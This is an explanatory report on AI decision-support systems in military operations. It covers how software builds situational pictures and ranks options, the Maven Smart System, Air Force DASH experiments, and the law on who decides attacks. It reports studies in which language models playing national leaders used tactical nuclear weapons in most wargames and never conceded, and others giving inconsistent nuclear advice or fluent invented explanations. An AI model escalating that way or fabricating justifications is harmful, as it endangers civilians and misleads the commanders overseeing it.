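# Who Decides When AI Evaluates Military Options, and What Standards Should Govern Its Errors

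## What do AI systems do in a military decision?

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to analyse information or recommend actions to a person who makes the formal decision. Armed forces use such software to find vehicles in satellite images, estimate what an opponent will do next, plan supply runs and match weapons to targets. The people and the software form a man-machine system, or human-machine team, in which they carry out one task and their joint result is what counts.

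*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied heavily on intricate decision trees. Such software follows written rules, so the same input always gives the same output. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. With machine learning, developers instead supply many examples, and the software derives statistical rules from them. This works better for messy problems, such as judging whether a smudge on the radar is a fishing boat, but it can leave users unsure why the system produced a given output.

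### One decision in four stages

The standard way to divide such a task into stages comes from research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, and the model is meant to help them decide which functions to automate and how far. The paper also warns that automation changes people's work and doesn't simply reduce it.

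An invented case illustrates the stages. A frigate has hit a mine. It cannot move under its own power, its air-search radar has failed, and night falls in an hour. The commander of the naval group must decide how to protect the frigate until morning.

The first step is acquiring information. Software collects radar plots from a coastal station and a patrol aircraft, a satellite image forty minutes old, and the positions that merchant ships broadcast. The frigate's engineer types in a damage report. People chose where the patrol aircraft flies, which also determines which stretch of sea nobody is watching.

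The next stage is analysis. The software merges radar plots that probably belong to the same vessel and compares the satellite image with labelled examples. It marks one contact as a probable armed boat, 60 nautical miles away and heading for the frigate at 20 knots, which gives the group three hours. An analyst looks at the label and may ask for a better image. This stage produces the situational picture, a shared account of where forces, civilians and objects are, what they are doing and how certain each item is.

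At the selection stage, the software generates courses of action, which are possible plans specifying who does what, when, where and with what means. A destroyer could leave the tanker convoy it is guarding and arrive in two hours. A helicopter could identify the contact before anyone commits a ship. A tug could tow the frigate in, covered by coastal missiles. Option evaluation is the scoring, filtering and ranking of these plans before anyone chooses. The software scores arrival time, fuel, and the risks to the frigate and convoy. It rules out the tug because a database lists it as under repair, and ranks the destroyer first. The ranking also depends on a human decision, perhaps made months earlier in an office, about how much weight to give the convoy's safety relative to the frigate's.

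The commander picks the destroyer. The software then drafts and transmits the orders, and the destroyer's crew turn the ship around.

Military writers more often use the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), devised by US Air Force colonel John Boyd. It matches the four stages fairly well. Wood and colleagues place building the picture under "observe" and "orient", and generating and ranking options under "decide". *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts the software by whether its output describes, predicts or prescribes, though many systems do more than one of these. Description and prediction contribute to the situational picture, while prescription depends on option evaluation. The distinction matters because a system can rank options sensibly for the picture it is given even when that picture is false.

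### The people, and the ways they can go wrong

The operator works with the system and checks its outputs, in this case a lieutenant at a console. The commander has the authority to order the action but may never see the system. The commander might instead receive a slide with three lines on it and the destroyer at the top. Decision authority is the recognised right to choose and order an action, with responsibility for the choice. For attacks, the ICRC holds that humans must make the legal judgements involved.

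If the tug left the repair yard that morning but nobody updated the database, the ranking is a machine decision error. This term covers any classification, ranking or recommendation that is wrong or unfit for its purpose, whether the fault lies in the model, the data or the settings. If the lieutenant passes the ranking on and the commander acts on it, it becomes an undetected error. The screen doesn't show the better plan, so nothing on it looks odd.

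Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine failed to flag. A lieutenant who never wonders about tugs may be making the second mistake. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. A lieutenant who sat through three false alarms last week might dismiss a warning about the armed boat. Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on the machine as much as its accuracy in the current conditions warrants. Conditions matter because a classifier that does well at noon in clear weather may do badly at dusk in rain.

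### Where decision support shades into autonomous weapons

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. An AI-DSS gives its output to a person, and nothing happens until that person acts. If the frigate carried a gun that detected the approaching boat and opened fire with no further human input, the gun would be an autonomous weapon, but the console ashore would still be decision support.

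Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons are clearly distinct on paper, but in practice they share many of their parts. Target-recognition and planning software that now advises a person could later control a weapon, so Holland Michel expects the known limits of decision support to appear in autonomous weapons too. Wood and colleagues, by contrast, treat the two as separate kinds of system and argue that a criticism of one will not always apply to the other. Each view is right about some faults. A classifier that confuses fishing boats with armed boats will do so in either kind of system, whereas a tired officer approving recommendations too quickly is a problem only in systems that rely on an officer's approval.

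Some military systems can either advise or act, depending on a setting. The American air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis date from the 1980s, and their operators can switch them into a mode that engages incoming missiles and aircraft automatically.

The line between an AI-DSS and an autonomous weapon can also blur with no change to the hardware. The ICRC worries about software that merges several analyses, each of which a person used to work on, into a single output. The person at the end can then only approve or reject a finished plan, and may become a "rubber stamp". Nadibaidze and colleagues make a similar point about the phrase "human in the loop", which describes a person's place in the process but not how well that person can judge. They are also wary of the word "support", since it implies that the software helps. How far an AI-DSS differs from an autonomous weapon in a given case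 therefore depends on what the approving person knew and how long they had to consider the plan.

Even software far removed from the weapon can influence military decisions. Software that schedules trucks chooses no targets, but it affects which guns have ammunition and therefore which attacks are possible.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented American AI-DSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to apply computer vision to drone video. Analysts could not keep up with the footage. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that by 2019 US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of it. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew after its employees protested in 2018, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International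 Studies (CSIS), distinguishes "Maven", the whole programme, including the models that recognise targets, from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that displays the models' results alongside many other feeds. News reports tend to confuse the two.

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI decision support system (AI-DSS) by six functions. The Maven Smart System illustrates all six.

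- Ingest: the software takes in data of many kinds and connects them in one knowledge base. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson that CSIS cites.
- Generate: it produces information to suit each user's role. Vision models put a yellow box around a possible target in a live video feed, and a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
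- Enable: users build their own displays and workflows, for example by running steps in parallel that used to follow one another.
- Automate: once a person approves, the software sends the target information and fire orders to artillery units.
- Share: users work from a common picture, cut to fit each one's role and security clearance. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, credits this feature with helping members of NATO to join a 2023 exercise.
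- Interface: the platform exchanges data directly with the system that controls Army and Marine Corps artillery, so nobody has to retype it.

Of the four stages, "ingest" mostly corresponds to acquisition and "automate" to carrying out. "Generate" covers both analysis and selection. In one of CSET's examples, a logistics planner receives a list of the units most likely to run short of ammunition, together with options for resupplying them. This is convenient, but it puts a statement of fact and a piece of advice on the same screen, and a person has to check each in a different way.

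Analysts also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Anthropic's model Claude had powered these tools up to the time CSIS wrote, in 2026, but the Pentagon was by then moving away from it because Anthropic had refused to give up contract terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Palantir's chief executive expected to integrate other companies' models. The model an operator uses may therefore change from one year to the next, even if the screen looks the same.

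### How far Maven has spread

The platform's first trial, with the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 it was central to how that corps chose targets. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported that a May 2024 contract would extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function. A year later it had about 20,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September. Mazol linked the latest increase to the war with Iran.

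In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands and organisations in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Poland signed a contract for it in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

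Some of these users work on logistics, readiness and budgeting rather than choosing targets, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Stanley also said that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The user count is therefore a poor guide to how many people handle recommendations about the use of force, but it does show how many now depend on one company's software for their view of a situation.

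### What "20 did the work of 2,000" measures

Using the Maven software, the XVIII Airborne Corps showed that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". This widely cited comparison comes from Probasco's study of the corps, for which the research team interviewed people involved and attended a development exercise in June 2023.

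This compares staff numbers at a similar level of output. The 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the corps was running Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begins with simulations and works up to live fire at practice targets. Probasco gives no accuracy figure for either cell, so the comparison cannot show whether the smaller one made more or fewer mistakes.

The headcount of 20 also covers only the people in the cell. It excludes the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped build the system and the thousands of people who, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, labelled and prepared the data for Maven in its early days. Satellites and networks also improved in the nearly two decades between the two cells, so some of the saving would probably have come without any AI. Still, software that carries a target file from analyst to decision-maker to gun crew replaces a great deal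 of manual work, and even a much smaller ratio would be a large change.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco now use "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for what AI might do elsewhere, in ammunition supply and in the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. Army leaders also have a goal of making 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions evenly, with one person on each, each decision would get 72 seconds of that person's attention.

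## How does AI build the situational picture and rank options, and where do errors enter?

Decision-support software takes in data, matches reports to objects, classifies the objects, generates options, removes the infeasible ones, scores and ranks the rest, and displays the result to a commander. These steps span the first three of the four stages, up to the point where a person chooses. Each step uses the previous step's output, so a small mistake about a boat can lead to a firm recommendation about a destroyer.

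### From scattered reports to one picture

Data go out of date at different speeds. The chart of the coast in the frigate example is good for years, but the forty-minute-old satellite image of the approaching boat was already out of date. At 20 knots, the boat covers about 13 nautical miles in forty minutes, so it could be anywhere within that distance of where the image shows it.

Old data can also introduce errors earlier, while the software is being trained. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) analysed the hazards of such software for air and missile defence. They warn of training data that is "faulty, old, or meaningless". In their ship-defence scenario, such data can let a hostile attack through or lead the ship to attack something that is not hostile.

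Next the software must work out which reports describe the same object. It projects the older sighting forward along the boat's course, draws a zone of uncertainty around that position, and merges the two reports if the new radar plot falls inside. Somebody chose the size of that zone. If it is too small, the software counts one boat twice, and if it is too large, the software treats two boats as one, which is probably worse for the frigate.

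The software can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose the patrol aircraft's sighting reaches the console directly and then again in the coastal station's summary. If the boat is initially as likely to be armed as unarmed, and such a sighting is four times as likely if it is armed than if it is not, one sighting raises the probability that the boat is armed to 80%. Software that mistakes the repeated report for a second, independent sighting calculates odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

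The system next classifies the input and assigns a confidence score. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) compares a trained model to a curve that developers fit through known examples. A classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. Where the developers supplied many similar examples, the curve is close to the truth. When an input is far from any example, the model still returns an answer, and its confidence may be high. Techniques for flagging unfamiliar inputs exist, but they require computing power and expertise, and existing systems often lack them.

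*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) shows how AI can fail in unfamiliar conditions, using the example of software that labels flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on images of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks very different. Operators can sometimes easily see that the labels have become less accurate, but not always. Probasco and colleagues therefore want systems to be tested carefully under varied operational conditions and users to be told where they perform badly.

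A confidence score is calibrated when it matches how often the label is correct. If a score is calibrated, nine in ten contacts labelled "armed boat, 90%" turn out to be armed boats. If only seven in ten do, the score is miscalibrated. The software may still rank the contacts sensibly, with the most likely armed boats at the top, but every later calculation that uses the 0.9 will be inaccurate.

A system that is accurate on single objects can still be likely to make a mistake across many. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of an inspection system that classifies 95% of images correctly and needs up to 30 images to cover one item. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong image in 30 is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. Errors may not be independent, since fog, for example, can spoil every image at once. The same arithmetic applies to a screen showing 30 contacts, each labeled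 with 95% accuracy. The operator should expect one or two wrong labels, and nothing on the screen marks which ones they are.

### From the picture to a ranked list

Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes one way software can generate options, in which the US Air Force splits the work into three functions. The first recommends actions against a target, the second ranks the forces best suited to each action, and the third adds any supporting forces the top matches need.

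A plan often goes wrong here because something was left out. Suppose the software sends the helicopter to identify the boat. The helicopter has enough range and fuel, and a crew is available, but its camera can't see through rain, and nobody gave the software a rule about rain. Everything the plan states is true, so to find the fault, the lieutenant has to notice that it doesn't account for rain.

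The software then removes plans that fail a check, such as having too little fuel or using a unit that the database lists as unavailable. Developers put this step early so that the software doesn't score thousands of plans that can't happen. But a filter that relies on an outdated record can remove a good option, as it did with the tug. The order of the checks matters too. If the software keeps only the ten fastest plans and scores civilian safety afterwards, it can discard a slower but safer plan before anyone considers it. A simple remedy is to show what the filter removed and why. With a one-line note such as "Tug: under repair, record last updated Tuesday", the lieutenant could phone the yard to check.

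The surviving plans get scores. A simple method is the weighted sum:

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is how well a plan does on criterion i, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and wᵢ is how much that criterion counts. The weights add up to 1. Take two invented plans for an attack:

| Option | Effect | Speed | Civilian safety | S with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | S with weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
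| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

With the first weights, A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 and B scores 0.71, so A ranks first. If some weight moves from effect and speed to civilian safety, B wins by 0.76 to 0.70, even though the facts about the target, the weapons and the civilians are the same. If effect and speed keep their original five-to-three ratio, the ranking flips once civilian safety carries about 32% of the weight.

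The software did the sum correctly both times, and a commander who sees only "A, 0.80" can't tell which weights it used.

Weighted sums also let a good score on one criterion offset a bad score on another. Under the first weights, A would still win, 0.72 to 0.71, even if its civilian-safety score were zero. A limit that nobody may trade away, such as a legal one, therefore has to go in the filter, as a condition a plan must meet before it is scored.

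The scores xᵢ can also introduce error, because somebody has to decide what counts as 0 and what counts as 1. If the speed scale runs from the slowest plan on the list to the fastest, adding one much slower plan squeezes the other plans' speed scores together, so speed makes less difference among them than one would expect from its weight.

Effect is even harder to estimate, because it depends partly on what an opponent will do. Probasco and colleagues point out that some of this uncertainty can't be removed. For example, tossing a fair coin many times shows that heads comes up half the time, but doesn't help predict the next toss. They also cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. The system may still display effect and speed to the same number of decimal places, even though the estimate of effect is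 less certain.

Finally, the software displays a few ranked plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments described below, said he wants computers to help present "the highest quality menu of decisions to the right commander". A menu is easy to choose from, but unless the designers add these details, it doesn't show how close the scores were, which weights produced them or what the filter removed.

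A language model may also write the explanation for each plan, and that explanation can be fluent but invented. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a question that says a surgeon is a boy's father, then asks how the surgeon is related to the boy. A "reasoning" model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are male. Its training text contained many versions of a well-known riddle to which "mother" is the right answer, and its reply fitted those versions. In the frigate case, a model might write that the convoy can spare the destroyer because nobody has seen a submarine nearby for a week, and a reader couldn't tell from the wording whether any report supported this.

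### What the Air Force's experiments measured

Some of the most detailed public figures on machine-made plans come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. Developers spend about two weeks building tools with their intended users, and the Air Force compares performance with and without the tools. Most of the official accounts are not independent, because they were written by Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for an Air Force command-and-control wing.

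The first DASH, in April 2025, tested software that works out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given object. Battle managers, who direct forces during combat, worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. Henley (2025) reported in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that decision time fell sevenfold and that the software generated three times as many valid solutions. Its error rate was about the same as the humans'. Because the battle managers used their existing tools first, practice may explain some of the gain in speed.

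That summer, DASH-2 moved on to choosing weapons for targets. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". The software was about 400 times faster per plan, but some of its plans weren't fully workable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to account for the right sensor in particular weather. As with the helicopter's camera, a constraint had been left out.

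The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) was more favorable, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts can be right, because people also write unworkable plans.

AI tools can produce more options than any crew can check by hand. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. These figures may come from different tools, but if they applied to the same one, 300 options would include about 90 invalid ones at 70% validity and 30 at 90%. More software therefore has to rank or filter the options, and people check only those that get through.

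In September 2025, DASH-3 tested how well people and AI tools generate whole courses of action. Six companies supplied the tools, and the participants came from the American, Canadian and British armed forces. One problem, protecting a disabled and drifting Navy vessel, was much like the frigate's. Henley reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The best tool reached 97%. Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations (outputs that a model makes up).

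The comparison favours the software in several ways, some of which Ohlund acknowledged in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training, gave them an hour and put them under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which the crews often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the winning tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. In a war, somebody would have to do this work while the data kept changing.

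Reporting the best of six tools also inflates the result. If six equally good tools each had a true success rate of 85% and each submitted 30 plans, the luckiest would score about 93% on average. The 48% for people, by contrast, isn't the best crew's score.

The tools had trouble with weather in DASH-2, but Henley reports that the DASH-3 simulation could not fully include it, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% is therefore poor evidence that developers have fixed the sensor problem. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. Still, the gap of 49 percentage points is large, and these caveats probably do not explain all of it.

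In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, a "multi-decision" version of DASH. DefenseScoop reports that each simulation combined three tools from different developers, one for each of the Air Force's three functions. One captain said a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and with the software they could finish five or six. Ohlund said the data were still being analyzed but early trends showed much faster decisions.

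Henley's account of MASH gives no viability figure for the combined system. Chaining the three tools could reduce accuracy. If each were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. Cruz and colleagues had also warned that an AI might choose the wrong action when another decision aid disagreed with it.

Another DASH in July 2026 again compared runs with and without the companies' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the DASH research lead as saying that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental resources, but gives no accuracy figures.

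The viability figures describe the plans the software produced. A commander would also want to know how many unworkable plans got past the crew, but none of these accounts, from the first DASH to the latest, reports what share the operators caught. The Air Force may hold useful data from MASH, where crews had to stress-test the software's logic and tell the developers about its limits. A proper detection rate, though, requires a known number of bad plans. The organisers could plant 50 flawed plans among 500, tell nobody which they were, and count how many of the 50 the crews approved.

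### Language models as military advisers

Language models are hard to test because users can ask them almost anything. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, writes courses of action and sends commands to vehicles. They expect operators to use such a tool for untested tasks.

*MA-Bench* (2026) points out that research on these models has mostly examined how they behave in a crisis rather than whether their plans are good. The benchmark tests operational planning. It weights mistakes by severity, rejects a plan outright for certain failings, and gives no credit for fluent prose.

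A small test of an AI adviser for air combat suggests why such systems should get no credit for fluency. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three pilots rated 15 answers from three language models, and each model averaged between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5. The pilots gave the system 4.33 for clarity and for correct terminology, but only 3.67 for the relevance of the source material it retrieved and for how well it used that material. With three raters, the gap between 3.67 and 4.33 is two points in total, so it is weak evidence at best.

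A second model could check the first one's work. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested this for compliance with the law of war, using 27 cases that human experts had already judged. Models that worked through checklists from military law experts agreed with the humans 88.9% of the time on average. They did substantially worse without the checklists, so the checking model depends on people having written down what to look for.

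When a system ranks options with a weighted sum, anyone with access to its settings can see the weight given to civilian safety, such as 0.2. A language model has no such setting, so researchers have to infer its priorities from a large number of answers in crisis scenarios. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for example, uses simulated conflicts to measure how often models choose civilian targets.

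In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, depending on the model. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice to the top of the ladder.

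GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain part of the difference. The result is still worrying because the technology is promoted mainly as help under time pressure.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, instead asked eight models for one-off advice on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended threats more often, from 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

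These findings look hard to reconcile with Payne's. Repetition explains part of the difference, because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance on each turn adds up to about 28% over a game. But reaching 64% to 86% would take a chance of roughly 6% to 12% per turn, so the set-up probably matters too. Payne's models faced an opponent over many turns and had a contest to win, while the benchmark's models answered a single multiple-choice question. A staff officer who consults a model repeatedly through a crisis would be somewhere between the two.

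For decision support, the inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may be the bigger worry. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, so a stricter set-up might produce more consistent answers. More consistent answers would not necessarily be more restrained, since Gemini, the most consistent model in these scenarios, also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

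Recommendations also varied with the country receiving the advice. On average, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed no model's rate by more than 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference between countries a bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use and advice to them might reasonably reflect that.

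The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has no correct answers and no human baseline, and its results apply only to the model versions tested. An earlier US–China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, which had no nuclear options, did include national-security experts, and the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'. Jensen and colleagues recommend that evaluators repeat every question, shuffle the options and vary the country before describing a model's tendencies, whereas an operator who asks once sees only one of the answers the model might have given.

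## Who has the legal authority to decide, and who answers for a mistake?

Software can rank military plans, but a person has to give the order, and the law of armed conflict places its duties on people. For attacks, the main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attack must stop if the target turns out to be civilian.

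If attacks on several targets would bring a similar military advantage, Article 57 also requires planners to choose the one they expect to endanger civilians least. A planner who follows a ranking that weights speed heavily could break this rule.

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Sending a destroyer to guard a disabled frigate is not an attack, and neither is scheduling trucks. Article 57 requires only "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations generally, which is much vaguer than its rules for attacks. Most of the detailed law therefore covers only attacks, which are just one part of what decision-support software helps plan.

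### Who plans, who decides, and which states the rule binds

Article 57 does not specify which ranks its duties apply to. When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that these duties applied only to officers commanding a battalion or larger unit, a position it withdrew in 2005. The United Kingdom stated in 1998 that the duty to call off an attack extends only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to do so.

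In the frigate example, suppose the group commander considers having the helicopter fire on the approaching boat. The commander clearly decides on the attack, and a staff officer who builds the strike plan from the software's options plans it. It is less clear whether the lieutenant who checks the labels does either. But if the commander sees only three lines on a slide, the lieutenant may be the last person able to verify anything, so reading Article 57 to exclude the lieutenant would be strange. The ICRC puts the duties on everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an operation.

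"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military ones. Lawyers therefore judge a decision by the information reasonably available when the person made it, not by what came out later. Time pressure is one of those circumstances, which is awkward when the force created the pressure itself, for example because headquarters demanded a decision every few seconds. The ICRC notes that armed forces have deliberately slowed operations to reduce civilian casualties, a technique called "tactical patience".

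Article 57 gives commanders reason both to use an AI-DSS and to distrust it. They have to assess information from all available sources, and software can go through more of it than a staff can. But the ICRC thinks that relying on one system's output alone, for example to conclude that a building is a military objective, is unlikely to be enough. Adding a second system analyzing the same satellite image would presumably not help much.

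More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including the United Kingdom and most of NATO. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither, so it binds none of the three in their recent war. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, fills much of this gap. An ICRC study of customary law includes the main precautions, and the United States accepts much of their substance but disputes some details.

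### How authority moves down the chain

No commander can approve every shot, so authority is delegated through orders and rules of engagement. An order gives a subordinate a task and the authority to carry it out. Rules of engagement are directions from governments and senior commanders on when, where and how military units may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids.

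A fleet commander might let any captain fire in self-defence, let the group commander attack armed boats heading for a frigate, and require headquarters to approve any attack likely to kill more than five civilians. US forces have used a threshold like this, called the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", to determine who must approve a strike.

An AI-DSS can undermine this arrangement without anyone noticing, because software may produce the estimate of expected civilian deaths. If the software estimates four deaths when a sound estimate would be nine, the decision stays with a more junior officer than the fleet commander intended. That officer has followed the rules, and headquarters is never told about the case.

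Someone also has to translate the rules into software settings. American rules of engagement in Iraq required "positive identification", meaning a reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one. Software has no setting for reasonable certainty, so someone has to choose the confidence score above which a contact appears on the target list. Whoever chooses it is interpreting a legal standard, perhaps without a lawyer's advice.

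### The people who decide earlier

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) divides the people around a military AI system into developers, who create it; users, who work with its output; and integrators, who fit it into an existing organisation. Integrators include project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and human factors specialists. They tell developers what the system is for and make sure users understand what the screen shows and can question it. The paper concerns decisions to go to war, but the division also applies to smaller decisions.

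Here is who decides what in the frigate example, with the headquarters staff who choose the settings on a separate line:

| Who | What they decide | Effect in the frigate example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Which examples the model learns from | How well it tells fishing boats from armed boats |
| Integrators | Which databases it reads and what it displays | Whether anyone sees that the tug's record is out of date |
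| Headquarters staff | Weights, thresholds and permitted uses | Whether the destroyer ranks above the helicopter |
| Lieutenant | Whether to query the output or pass it on | What reaches the commander's slide |
| Commander | Which action to order | What actually happens |

Integrators get little attention when they do their job well. Müller and colleagues use Japanese naval codes in the Second World War to show the harm bad integration can do. The mathematics behind most cryptography is robust, but Japanese users repeated codewords, which helped the Americans discover the plan to attack Midway. Better training might have prevented this.

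The Japanese navy could in principle have found out that its codes had failed. Müller and colleagues point out that nobody can check advice to start a war in the same way, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the war. Advice about a single boat is easier to check, because somebody can inspect the wreck.

Companies can also limit what the software may do, which was the issue in Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under that policy, the Pentagon and the law would determine which uses are permitted. This division of authority is defensible, but it makes the quality of the Pentagon's own rules matter more.

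Most developers and integrators don't "plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57's sense. An engineer who trained a classifier two years ago had no particular attack in mind. Staff who set a threshold for one campaign come closer to planning an attack, especially if they know which neighbourhoods the software will search. In general, the treaty's most specific duties fall on the people at the end of the process, who control the fewest of the choices in the table.

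### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

The main American policy on machines and the use of force is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires weapon designs to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a Department of Defense release on the 2023 version, anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

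Liang notes that "appropriate levels" of human judgment has lacked a clear definition. Some of this vagueness is deliberate. The United States told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 that no single level suits every weapon and situation. That is sensible, since a missile defence system and a sniper's drone call for different supervision, but a vague standard also makes a breach hard to prove.

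Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that the directive's more basic problem is that it doesn't cover AI-DSS at all. They think policymakers have neglected such software because they assume it preserves human judgment as long as a human gives the order. Rosen and Anderson-Samways disagree because these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

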